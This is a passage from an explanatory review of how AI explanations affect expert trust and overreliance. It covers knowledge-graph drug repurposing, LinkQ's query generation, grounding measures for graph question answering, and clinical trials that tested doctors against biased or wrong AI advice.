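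Experts can misread even a display they like. Thicker lines marked edges that had more influence on the model, but experts could easily mistake them for stronger biological effects. They would then draw a false conclusion about the drug even though the explanation was faithful to the model.

Newer systems try to produce paths that experts will find more informative. *Rewarding Explainability in Drug Repurposing with Knowledge Graphs* (Nunes, Badreddine and Pesquita, 2025) addresses explanations that are true but uninformative, like the film path that ran through "drama". Its example for sunitinib and kidney cancer is that sunitinib is a cancer drug, cancer drugs treat cancer, and kidney cancer is a cancer.

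Their system, REx, trains an agent to walk through the graph, as PGPR does. If the agent reaches the disease, it earns a reward equal to the path's average information content, which is higher when the path passes through rarely mentioned entities. In the basic version, the information content of an entity is −log(share of triples that contain it). In base 10, an entity found in a tenth of all triples scores 1, and one found in a thousandth scores 3. REx refines this by grouping similar entities and counting each type of relation separately.

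The reward for informative paths did not make the predictions worse. On one of the three graphs tested, REx ranked the correct answer first in 33.8% of cases, compared with 29.5% without that reward. Two life-science graduates preferred its explanations to those of an older system in all ten cases they rated, though this was a small test.

Rarity is only a rough guide to what makes an explanation good. On the same graph, REx often relied on shared side effects, but two drugs that both damage hearing do not necessarily treat the same cancer. In REx, "fidelity" means whether a path reaches the disease, which is a much weaker test than faithfulness. The researchers also propose using REx to explain other models' predictions, which would make its paths post-hoc explanations.

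### Explanations for different types of expert

Nunes, Guerreiro and Pesquita (2026), in *Agentic Personas for Adaptive Scientific Explanations with Knowledge Graphs*, extended REx to suit different types of expert. They collected comments on explanations from 11 experts, sorted them into two groups, and had a language model write a profile of an imaginary expert for each. "Elena" wants detailed biological mechanisms, while "Leo" wants a short explanation built around one main connection. During training, a language model playing Elena or Leo rated the paths, which saved an estimated 250 hours of experts' time. The ratings became part of the agent's reward.

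The researchers then recruited 22 people with biomedical backgrounds and used three questions to match each to Elena or Leo. Each participant compared ordinary and adapted explanations for ten drug-disease pairs. Those matched to Elena preferred the adapted version 76.0% of the time, and those matched to Leo 63.3%. They also gave the adapted explanations higher average ratings for validity, relevance and completeness.

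People clearly preferred these explanations, but matching them to the reader may not be the reason. No participant saw the explanation meant for the other type of expert, so perhaps everybody would have preferred Leo's shorter version. For adapted explanations, the language model that put the paths into words also received the profile, so the wording may have mattered as much as the choice of path. Leo's profile was based on only two written responses and Elena's on 13, and participants matched to Leo agreed poorly in their ratings.

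The study did not measure whether anyone made better decisions, because participants rated explanations and chose favourites but did not have to separate good drug candidates from bad ones. Researchers could test this by giving experts right and wrong predictions with ordinary, matched and mismatched explanations, and counting how many of each they accept.

### What experts can change

An expert who finds a weak path in TxGNN can reject the drug, but that does not change how the model ranks other drugs. The interface lets users hide an entire type of path, such as those that connect two proteins through a body part. Several participants used this to remove links they considered meaningless, but this changed only the display, and the model still used those links. Wang and colleagues planned to use such feedback in training later.

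Experts have more direct control in *molIEreVIS* (Alnouri, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2026), a prototype built around a system in use at the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim. The system looks for new uses for a drug by scoring diseases that its known mechanism might treat. Each score is a weighted sum of evidence from genetics, other molecular data and published research. Because the formula is simple, experts can change the weights and see how the ranking changes, such as by giving less weight to published research when little exists on a new drug. They can also look up paths in a medical knowledge graph as a separate check, but these paths do not affect the score. Three company experts tried the prototype in a qualitative study, which is enough to find problems with the design but not to show that changing the weights leads to better choices of drugs.

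## LinkQ: a language model that answers from a knowledge graph

Most people cannot query a knowledge graph directly. To list every drug that acts on a certain protein, for example, a researcher has to write a query in a specialised computer language, using the graph's own codes for the protein and the relation. Language models can translate ordinary questions into these queries. *LinkQ* (Li, Appleby and Suh, 2024) presents a system that does this and gives people several ways to check the result.

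### Writing a query or reading retrieved facts

In LinkQ, the language model writes a query and the graph's database software runs it. A query is a pattern of triples with blanks. The pattern for finding films that have won the Oscar for Best Picture is (?, award received, Q102427), where Q102427 is the award's code in Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph. The software returns every film that fits the blank, including winners too recent to be in the model's training data.

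The other common design is graph retrieval, often called GraphRAG. Software collects facts that seem relevant and puts them in the model's prompt, and the model writes the answer. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind for food scientists. Its graph, FoodAtlas, links foods, chemicals and diseases using facts that software extracted from more than 155,000 scientific papers.

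Both designs can give a wrong answer even if every fact in the graph is true, for example by looking up the wrong entity or missing one. When Li and colleagues demonstrated LinkQ to five data scientists, the model used the code for the Best Director award in a question about Best Picture. In a plain chat version of the food system, someone asked why spinach is good for gout. The software recognised gout as a disease but missed spinach, so it never searched for spinach.

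The query can also be wrong even when the entities are right. When asked for the world's ten tallest mountains, LinkQ listed mountains in the United States, probably because the query compared heights in feet with heights in metres without converting them. Denali, at 20,310 feet, would then rank above Everest, at 8,849 metres.

Finally, the model's summary can go beyond the facts. FoodAtlas records that oat bran contains linoleic acid and that linoleic acid is negatively correlated with high cholesterol. A model could easily turn these two facts into advice that oat bran lowers cholesterol, which neither establishes. LinkQ's model also writes a summary, but users can compare it with a table of the query results.

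### LinkQ's steps and visual aids

Li, Appleby and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems*, describe a later version of LinkQ that works in four steps:

1. **Refining the question.** If the question is vague, the model suggests more precise versions that the graph could answer.
2. **Exploring the graph.** The model asks the software to search for names and chooses from the matches, for example the film *The Godfather* instead of the books. It then looks up that entity's relations and follows them to other entities if necessary.
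3. **Writing the query.** The model writes a query with the codes it has found. The user can inspect and edit the query before running it.
4. **Summarising the results.** The model describes what the query returned.

Five visual aids help users check this process:

- A state diagram highlights the step that LinkQ is working on.
- A query editor shows the code with the model's explanation of it.
- A table gives the name and a short description for each code in the query.
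- A query graph draws the pattern of triples, with the blanks in a different colour.
- A results graph fills in those blanks with what the query found.

The table of codes is the simplest of the five, and it exposed the confusion between Best Director and Best Picture. None of them is designed to catch unit errors, though the model's summary in the mountain example included a warning about one.

Looking up the codes makes the queries much more accurate. On 120 test questions of five types, LinkQ's queries were accurate 77.5% of the time on average, compared with 27.5% for GPT-4 alone. LinkQ did best on comparisons (91.7%) and worst on questions whose answer has to meet several conditions (54.2%). The test measured only the accuracy of queries, so it doesn't show whether LinkQ answers more questions correctly than GPT-4 would from memory.

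### Fourteen practitioners and some wrong answers

Li and colleagues then watched 14 practitioners use LinkQ for 60 to 90 minutes each while thinking aloud. All had worked with knowledge graphs and language models, and eight rated themselves as graph experts. They asked questions about Wikidata and about BRON, a graph of cybersecurity facts that was close to their own work. The researchers deliberately included questions that LinkQ tended to get wrong. They also told participants that LinkQ would make mistakes and showed them an example.

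Participants still tended to overtrust the answers. When LinkQ returned *Gladiator* as the winner of Best Picture in 2023, one participant remembered that the film was old but suggested that its sequel, which came out in 2024, might have won. Another asked about security flaws in Google Chrome. LinkQ wrongly returned none, and the participant reasoned that a browser with so much support probably had none. An empty result can mean that nothing exists, that the graph lacks the fact, or that the query was wrong, and LinkQ often gave too little explanation for people to tell which.

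Expertise changed how people checked answers but did not prevent overtrust. Graph experts studied the query before running it, and if it looked like one they would have written, they generally believed the answer. One was certain the answer would be correct before seeing it. People with little graph experience almost never looked at the query. Across the group, seven participants followed links to the graph's own pages, and five looked up related facts, such as the full cast of a film. Four accepted answers without further checks.

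The state diagram was the participants' favourite aid, and Li and colleagues suspect that it contributed most to the overtrust. It shows that LinkQ is searching for an entity but not whether it has found the right one. This overtrust is more worrying than overtrust in a post-hoc explanation, because the participants could see the exact query that the database ran to get LinkQ's results and were unusually well equipped to check it.

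The study had no control group that used LinkQ without the visual aids, so it cannot show how much they contributed to misplaced trust. Participants might have trusted a plain chat window just as much. Li and colleagues do not report how many right and wrong answers participants accepted, so nobody can calculate a rate of overreliance. Three of the 14 participants had also helped design LinkQ, and people thinking aloud may voice an excuse for an odd answer without believing it. The study is good evidence that experts can explain away errors, but not of how often they do.

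A stronger study would randomly assign people to different displays and include both right and wrong answers. *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled comparison with 204 people, though it tested diagrams of a model's arguments instead of database queries. It found that the diagrams made people's trust better calibrated on verbal problems but worse calibrated on visual ones.

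LinkQ users can control the current answer by editing the query or telling the model what to change, and eight participants worked with the model to correct its queries. But when users asked a follow-up question, the model often wrote a new query instead of building on the corrected one.

Lee and colleagues designed VArify partly in response to this kind of overtrust. It shows users the evidence before the answer. Users can replace a wrongly matched food or disease, edit the smaller questions the system sent to the graph, and regenerate the answer. Six people with food-science experience tried it, and some traced a suspicious answer back to a wrong match. But when the system failed to retrieve a fact they didn't already know, they couldn't tell it was missing. This study also had no control group, so it doesn't show that seeing the evidence first reduces overreliance.

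### Answers that come from memory

A language model connected to a knowledge graph still has the many facts it learned in training. It can answer from memory and then cite a matching triple it didn't need. It can also take part of an answer from the graph and fill in the rest from memory.

*Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) illustrates the second problem with a request for all American directors who have made a film with a Best Actor Oscar winner. The system first has to find the winners and the directors who worked with them, including Tom Hooper. It then has to remove the directors who are not American, a step many systems leave to the language model's memory. In the example, the model mistakes Hooper, who is British, for an American and keeps him in the answer. A user who checked the path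 from the Oscar to Hooper would find every link true, so the check would not reveal the error.

Their own system, CCoR, runs both parts as queries. One follows relations from the award to its winners and then to their directors, and the other checks each director's nationality in the graph. This also avoids a shortcut in some older systems, which keep only a few entities at each step. Cutting 97 winners to three, for example, loses every director who worked only with the other 94.

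Liu and colleagues defined the knowledge-grounded rate to measure how much a system relies on the graph. Each answer scores 1 if it comes entirely from running queries on the graph, 0.5 if the graph supplies only part of it, such as a list of candidates, and 0 if it comes from the model's memory. The rate is the average score. If a system answers 50 questions entirely from the graph, 30 partly and 20 from memory, its rate is (50 × 1 + 30 × 0.5 + 20 × 0) ÷ 100 = 65%.

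The table shows results for five methods that all use the same language model, GPT-4.1-mini. The two question sets are WebQSP, which has mostly simple questions, and CWQ, which has harder ones. F1 measures accuracy by combining the share of a method's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers that it finds.

| | WebQSP: grounded rate | WebQSP: F1 | CWQ: grounded rate | CWQ: F1 |
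|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers directly (IO) | 0% | 47.7% | 0% | 32.1% |
| Model reasons step by step (CoT) | 0% | 46.4% | 0% | 35.2% |
| Think-on-Graph (ToG) | 56.5% | 57.5% | 30.3% | 41.2% |
| Plan-on-Graph (PoG) | 63.3% | 64.0% | 37.1% | 42.2% |
| CCoR | 90.4% | 78.0% | 69.1% | 57.8% |

The first two methods have no access to the graph and still reach an F1 of up to 47.7%, so a correct answer is weak evidence that a system used its graph. ToG and PoG search the graph, but on the harder questions they rely heavily on memory. On 500 CWQ questions with an explicit condition, like the one about nationality, the grounded rate was only 24.2% for ToG, 36.4% for PoG and 61.9% for CCoR.

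The rate is a limited measure of faithfulness because it records where an answer came from, not whether the query matched the question. LinkQ's list of American mountains would therefore score 1. Liu and colleagues also designed the measure and the system that does best on it, and the three scores correspond exactly to CCoR's three ways of producing an answer. Their combined score, the rate multiplied by F1, doesn't show whether the grounded answers are the correct ones. If half of a system's answers are grounded and half are correct, it scores 25% even if none of the grounded answers is correct.

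An answer can be correct and grounded while the reasoning is wrong. *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (Cattaneo, Luschi and Justus, 2025) gives the example of a question about whether the grandchild of Gregory the Illuminator is a saint. The right path runs from Gregory to his child, then to his grandchild, and then to "saint". But Gregory is a saint too, so the shortest path goes directly from him to "saint". The paper also cites an estimate that only 30% to 60% of the questions in several popular test sets, including WebQSP and CWQ, are factually correct. The comparison between methods may still hold despite such errors, but the exact percentage scores deserve little weight.

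### Swapping and removing facts

Changing the facts is a more direct way to test whether an answer depends on the graph. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, gave six language models 125 questions, each with 50 facts that were either about the right subject or taken from another question. When the models could also use their own knowledge, their average score fell from 0.627 with the right facts to 0.231 with the wrong ones, where 1 is a perfect match with the correct answers.

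With the wrong facts, the models scored 0.551 on questions they could already answer without a graph and 0.006 on the rest, so memory explains almost all of the score that remained. Anybody who thought the remaining correct answers came from the facts in the prompt would have been misled.

When the models were given the wrong facts, telling them to use only the supplied facts lowered their score to 0.005, mainly because they declined to answer. The instruction is therefore useful when people need to check where an answer came from. But when the right facts are in the prompt, an answer from memory can look the same as one from the graph, even if it cites the graph correctly.

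The graph still helps when the model doesn't know the answer. On a new set of difficult questions from Cattaneo and colleagues, GPT-5-mini found a correct answer 31.4% of the time on its own and 78.2% of the time when given facts from the best retrieval method.

These experiments measure reliance on the graph across many questions, but a user needs to know which facts mattered for one answer. Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues (2025) try to show this in *KGRAG-Ex*. Their system builds a graph from medical texts and finds the shortest path between the terms in a question. It turns the path into text, which it uses to retrieve passages for a language model. To find which parts of the path mattered, it removes one node (an entity), edge (a relation) or sub-path (usually a whole triple) at a time and runs the model again to see whether the answer changes.

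One example is an exam question about a baby whose missing kidneys caused a lack of amniotic fluid, which in turn caused underdeveloped lungs. The correct answer is the medical term for this pattern, "a sequence", because each problem follows from the one before. KGRAG-Ex found a path from the underdeveloped lungs through high blood pressure in the lungs to the lack of fluid.

| Removed from the path | Model's answer |
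|---|---|
| Nothing | An association |
| The node for high blood pressure in the lungs | A sequence |
| The edge "has risk factor" | A sequence |
| The whole triple containing that edge | An association |

The explanation for users describes the high blood pressure as "the most important condition for answering the question". The condition did have a large effect on the answer, but the model was right only when the condition or its link to the lack of fluid was missing. A doctor would probably read the explanation as support for the original answer. Showing how the answer changed would be far more useful, because it would reveal that the model was easily swayed.

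The last row of the table is also odd because deleting a relation changed the answer, but deleting the entire triple containing it did not. The model may have reacted to the broken sentence left by the deletion rather than to the loss of a medical fact. Removal tests on language models always carry this risk because each removal changes the wording as well as the information.

As expected, sub-paths had the strongest effect in both sets of exam questions, accounting for 57 of 128 cases in one and 23 of 37 in the other, because removing a sub-path takes away the most information. The method needs about 20 runs of the model per question, compared with more than 60 for an earlier method that removes a few words at a time. *XGRAG* (2026) describes a similar test that measures how far the meaning of the answer shifts, so it can also detect smaller changes. Balanos and colleagues report no test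 with users, so it is unknown whether these explanations help anyone reject a wrong answer.

### Film recommendations with retrieved facts

*X-KGRank* (Rajpurohit and Patel, 2026) applies graph retrieval to recommendations. A model trained on viewers' ratings ranks the films, and a separate language model then writes a two-sentence post-hoc explanation of each recommendation. The prompt includes a path from the graph only for the less popular half of the 3,704 films. For the rest, the language model relies on what it learned in training, so the explanations are not grounded in a path.

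The paths often contain little information about the film. In one test, a viewer asked for a mind-bending thriller with a twist, and the system suggested *What Lies Beneath*, which fits, and *Twister*, a film about tornadoes. Both had the same path, which ran through *Girl, Interrupted* and another viewer who had rated it. The language model then described *Twister* as a mind-bending thriller with unexpected twists, repeating the viewer's request as if it were a fact about the film.

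The graph contains only ratings, genres and links between films that the same people rated. It has no directors or actors, so the language model has to get these from memory. One model wrote that John Landis had directed *52 Pick-Up* with Dan Aykroyd in the cast. John Frankenheimer directed the film, and Aykroyd is not in it. Restricting each step to links in the graph, as PEARLM does, would prevent made-up facts like these in a path, but not in free text.

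Rajpurohit and Patel scored explanations in 16 cases automatically for features such as length, sentence structure and whether the text mentioned the film's title. They did not test the explanations with users. The model that invented the director scored 0.97 out of 1, slightly above a larger model (0.94) whose explanations were more accurate. Rajpurohit and Patel acknowledge that the score does not measure factual accuracy and that a proper evaluation would need human judges.

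The recommendations were better than a list of the most popular films (ranking quality, or NDCG, of 0.296 against 0.253), but that improvement comes from the ranking model. The language model's text doesn't affect the order of the films, so a viewer who corrected the false claim about *Twister* would get a better explanation but wouldn't change the film's place in the list.

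## Doctors advised by a model that is wrong

The studies of insulin doses and drug candidates did not report how often experts followed bad advice. Measuring this requires giving doctors advice that the researchers know is wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, using models they had deliberately biased.

### A model that diagnosed pneumonia from age

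The participants were 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who worked in hospitals in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure (severe trouble breathing), including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged whether each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) was a cause. A patient could have more than one cause.

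According to The Hospitalist, a news publication for hospital doctors, participants assessed two patients without AI, then six with a model's predictions, and finally one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a biased one. One biased model, for example, gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see an explanation with each prediction and 231 to see the prediction alone.

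Without AI, participants were right in 73.0% of their judgements. The table shows how much each kind of help changed that figure, in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, explanations reduced the harm by 2.3 points before rounding, which could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 2.7-point increase in harm to a 7.2-point reduction. The trial therefore shows that these explanations did not cancel the harm, but they might have removed over half of it.

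Most of the harm came from false alarms. Participants became worse at ruling out diseases the patient did not have, and explanations did little to change that.

Taken at face value, these figures imply that doctors shown explanations would be less accurate on average than at baseline if the model were biased for more than about a third of patients (4.4 ÷ 13.5). Without explanations, the threshold would be about a fifth (2.9 ÷ 14.2).

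### What the heat maps showed

The explanations were heat maps, which colour the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the model. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reproduces two of them. The standard model's map highlights the lung of a patient with pneumonia, while the biased model's map highlights the collarbones, chest bones and spine of a patient without pneumonia. The researchers had trained the biased model to predict age, which shows in bone density, and presented its output as a likelihood of pneumonia. Another biased model predicted heart failure in overweight people, and its explanation highlighted body fat, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023).

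Pneumonia is an infection of the lungs, so a clinician who saw the bones light up had good reason to ignore the prediction. The map appears to have been faithful to the model and implausible as medicine, which is exactly the combination that ought to expose a bad model. (The shuffled explanations at Zhongshan tested something different, since there the researchers had altered the reasons and left the recommended dose alone.)

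Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had thought the maps were obvious and was surprised that they made so little difference. She said clinicians have to understand what an explanation is meant to communicate as well as what it shows. Clinicians who think the coloured area marks the disease, rather than the area the model relied on, may not see it as a warning. Others may have assumed that the model had found something in the bones that people overlook. A heat map cannot correct that assumption, because it shows where the model's evidence was but not what it was.

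Even a clinician who reads the map correctly must then discard the prediction, which is hard after seeing a high score for pneumonia. Participants also saw only three biased predictions each, probably too few to notice that age was driving them. They treated patients but did not specialise in reading images or in how such models work, and specialists might have understood the maps better.

### Choosing a dose in intensive care

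Unlike diagnoses, many treatment decisions have no right answer. For example, doctors disagree about the best doses for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluids and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for 16 sepsis cases each.

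Each doctor saw different patients under each of four conditions: no advice, the doses other doctors had prescribed, a dose from a system called AI Clinician, or a dose from the same system with a list of the patient features that had influenced it most. The researchers compared each prescription with those of doctors who had seen the same patient without advice, and counted a difference in either direction as a shift.

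| | Shift in fluids (ml per hour) | Shift in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | – | 83 |
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 | 83 |
| AI dose | 90 | 0.05 | 79 |
| AI dose and explanation | 85 | 0.05 | 83 |

The AI's advice changed prescriptions significantly, but adding an explanation made no substantial difference to how much they changed. Doctors also took hardly any longer when they had an explanation to read, unlike the drug experts who judged TxGNN's predictions. Nagendran and colleagues suggest that the dose alone may have persuaded everyone who was open to persuasion, or that a list of features was too basic to add anything. Several doctors said the listed features made no physiological sense.

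Seeing other doctors' doses did not significantly change what doctors prescribed. The model and the other doctors recommended different doses, so this doesn't show that doctors trust a machine more than their colleagues. The experiment also doesn't show whether anyone prescribed better, because without an agreed best dose, a large shift could be a sensible correction or a mistake.

### Ratings and behaviour

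After the experiment, the doctors rated the explanations about 2 out of 5 for usefulness. These ratings did not correlate with how closely each doctor had followed the AI's dose when it came with an explanation. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that self-reports are a questionable way to evaluate explanations for clinical experts.

However, their evidence doesn't distinguish doctors who ignored the explanation from doctors who used it to spot and reject a bad dose. The second group would count as less influenced, even though they could truthfully call the explanation useful. Telling the two groups apart requires advice that is known to be good or bad.

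In a later experiment, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), the same group put 19 intensive care doctors in a simulated hospital room with a mannequin, a monitor and an experimenter playing the nurse. The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses and prescribed once before and once after seeing a safe or unsafe recommendation, which appeared with four kinds of explanation at once.

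The doctors' gaze settled on the AI screen more often when the recommendation was unsafe, an average of 962 times compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all the extra attention went to the recommended dose. Their gaze settled on each explanation an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, but this difference was not statistically significant. The study was too small to rule out a real increase, but it provides no evidence that doctors turned to the explanations to work out what was wrong. The doctors' ratings of each explanation's usefulness did not correlate with how much they had looked at it.

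People can also misjudge their own understanding. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 51 studies, describes one in which 27 eye doctors often overestimated how well they had understood a model's outputs. Research on trust still relies mostly on self-reports. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviews 140 studies, of which 57 measured trust explicitly. Forty-one of those 57 used self-reports, 17 observed behaviour and only six measured whether trust matched the system's reliability.

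### What the 2026 reviews add

The trials by Jabbour and Nagendran both date from 2023, and almost half the studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed appeared in 2025. The newer evidence looks much more favourable only if one ignores what the researchers measured. This table covers studies that measured each outcome directly.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 |
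| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Protection against wrong advice | 6 | 2 |

Of the other four studies of wrong advice, two found that explanations made matters worse, one found no effect and one had mixed results. Six studies are too few for a firm conclusion, but they are the ones that address the usual safety argument for explanations. Study quality is a problem across the field. The median study had ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias.

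One of those eight had 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans each under three conditions. The surgeons were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. Adding the heat map yielded about seven more correct readings out of 875, a difference that was not statistically significant. When a heat map led a surgeon to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time. The surgeons worked through the conditions in sequence, so practice may also have contributed to the improvement, as at Zhongshan.

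In another of the eight studies, 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer cases with increasingly elaborate explanations, from a confidence score to maps of the tumour. Their accuracy fell as the detail increased, and they found the explanations harder to understand, but their trust did not change.

Strong and colleagues give a more encouraging count. They found 53 studies that featured explanations or displays of uncertainty. Of these, 38 reported benefits such as better accuracy or easier interpretation, and 22 reported drawbacks, so at least seven reported both. A benefit does not always mean that doctors caught errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, tested only cases in which the advice was correct, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have improved their accuracy.

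Strong and colleagues cite an experiment that varied whether the advice was right. Clinicians who saw explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones than clinicians who saw none. This is direct evidence that explanations can help. However, the review also lists the experiment among three in which reliance was sometimes associated with overreliance or a related bias. Accuracy and overreliance can rise together, as they did in the invented example of 100 cases.

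### Are better explanations the answer?

A heat map is arguably a crude explanation, and the 2023 trials provide little evidence about good ones. Ud Din and colleagues largely agree, and found the most consistently positive results for explanations based on examples, such as similar past cases or an altered image that would have changed the model's answer. A doctor has to compare these examples with the patient, but can look at a heat map passively.

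There is little evidence for this from clinicians. The largest study of examples had 118 participants, who understood and trusted altered images more than heat maps, but they were not experts. Explanations protected people from wrong advice in two small studies. In one, ten clinicians saw arguments for and against a diagnosis. In the other, 16 clinicians saw similar cases, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a contrary result from an experiment by Prinster and others, in which radiologists did better with explanations that pointed to features of the image than with prototypes, which are typical examples.

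Improving heat maps may not be enough to reduce doctors' overreliance on wrong suggestions. In an experiment that Ud Din and colleagues discuss separately, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions with explanations the researchers designed by hand. Neither heat maps alone nor heat maps with numerical details reduced overreliance.

Written reasoning is a more serious alternative. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, an older language model. The output was either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Each radiologist assessed 20 cases.

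Step-by-step reasoning produced the best results. Radiologists who saw it were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a bare diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped doctors identify the model's errors, but their figures for wrong advice give that little support:

| | Wrong diagnosis followed |
|---|---|
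| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30.4% |
| List of five diagnoses | 63.3% to 80.0% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses much less often when the model gave step-by-step reasoning than when it gave a list, but about as often as when it gave almost no explanation.

Part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning came from more accurate advice: GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when asked to reason this way, compared with 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. When the researchers kept only cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. However, that comparison leaves out many of the cases where advice could have made a difference, and a separate analysis that adjusted for the model's correctness still favoured the reasoning.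 The reasoning may well be useful, but perhaps more by helping doctors accept correct diagnoses than by helping them spot wrong ones.

### Vignettes and real patients

The other part of the objection is that written cases are artificial. Doctors in a hospital can examine the patient again, talk to colleagues and learn over months how a system behaves. Ud Din and colleagues found no study that followed clinicians long enough to see whether their reliance became better calibrated.

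But vignettes can also make errors easier to catch. Half of the AI predictions in the 2023 diagnosis trial came from biased models, and the heat maps highlighted clearly irrelevant parts of the body. Errors in a working hospital system would probably be rarer and less obvious, and busy doctors might be less alert to them.

The few trials in real clinics have had mixed results. In one, 45 emergency physicians received predictions and heat maps while they examined chest X-rays for COVID-19. The model was accurate, yet the physicians did not change their diagnoses. Another trial, in three medical centres, reported significantly better diagnoses. The emergency department result is not reassuring either, because doctors who ignore a system avoid its mistakes but gain nothing when it is right.

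### Experience, training and silence

Experience seems to protect doctors only partly from wrong advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and others in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, some with deliberately wrong AI suggestions. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct readings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Explanations may widen this gap. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarises skin-disease experiments by Xu and others in which lay people who saw explanations relied more on the AI, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

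A more extreme result comes from a much smaller sample. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, tested a program that underlines sentences in a child's records matching the official criteria for autism, then suggests a diagnosis by counting the criteria. When the suggestion was wrong, trainees were right 0% of the time and fully trained clinicians 66.67% of the time. Confidence was high whether or not the program was right. The trainees' failure is worrying because the underlined text let them check the evidence themselves. However, the published percentages imply that only ten decisions were made with wrong advice, four by trainees and six by fully trained clinicians.

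Teaching doctors about AI may not be enough to keep wrong advice from misleading them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which such advice misled physicians despite their training in AI literacy.

A designer could also withhold advice that is likely to be wrong instead of explaining it. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians treating the same kind of respiratory failure. For the conditions where the model was usually wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw the model's predictions. Replacing those predictions with a message that the model "defers to you" recovered part of the loss.

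It also created a new error, in that clinicians who saw the message failed to treat a disease more often than clinicians who worked without AI. They had all confirmed beforehand that the message did not mean the patient was free of the disease, but some may still have read it that way. The researchers also used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide. A real system would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong, and would still show some harmful ones.

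## What many experiments show about explanations and reliance

Most of the medical experiments were small, and few tested wrong advice. Pooled analyses combine many studies, so one unusual group of doctors affects the results less. But they can only include outcomes that the original researchers measured, and researchers have measured trust much more often than overreliance.

### A weak link between explanations and trust

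Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between the explainability of AI systems and people's trust in them. Squared, this means explainability is associated with about 4% of the variation in trust. If half the people in a study saw explanations and half did not, a correlation of this size would mean that a random person who saw explanations would trust the system more than a random person who did not about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

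Atf and Lewis call the link between explanations and trust "moderate" in their summary and "weak" in their results, and it is weak by the scale they use. About 78% of the variation between the studies' results reflects real differences rather than chance. The estimated spread implies that the true correlation in most new settings would lie between about 0 and 0.37. A designer therefore can't tell from the average whether a particular explanation will affect trust noticeably or hardly at all.

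Even a strong correlation would not show whether trust is calibrated. For a system that is right in 80 of 100 cases, one kind of explanation might raise trust by 1 point in every case, while another might raise it by 2 points in the 80 right cases and lower it by 3 points in the 20 wrong ones. Both raise average trust by 1 point, but only the second helps people spot errors.

### People with AI, people alone and AI alone

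Performance is a better test than trust. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that each measured people alone, an AI system alone, and people working with the system. It reports the differences as Hedges' g, which uses standard deviations so that results in different units can be combined. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

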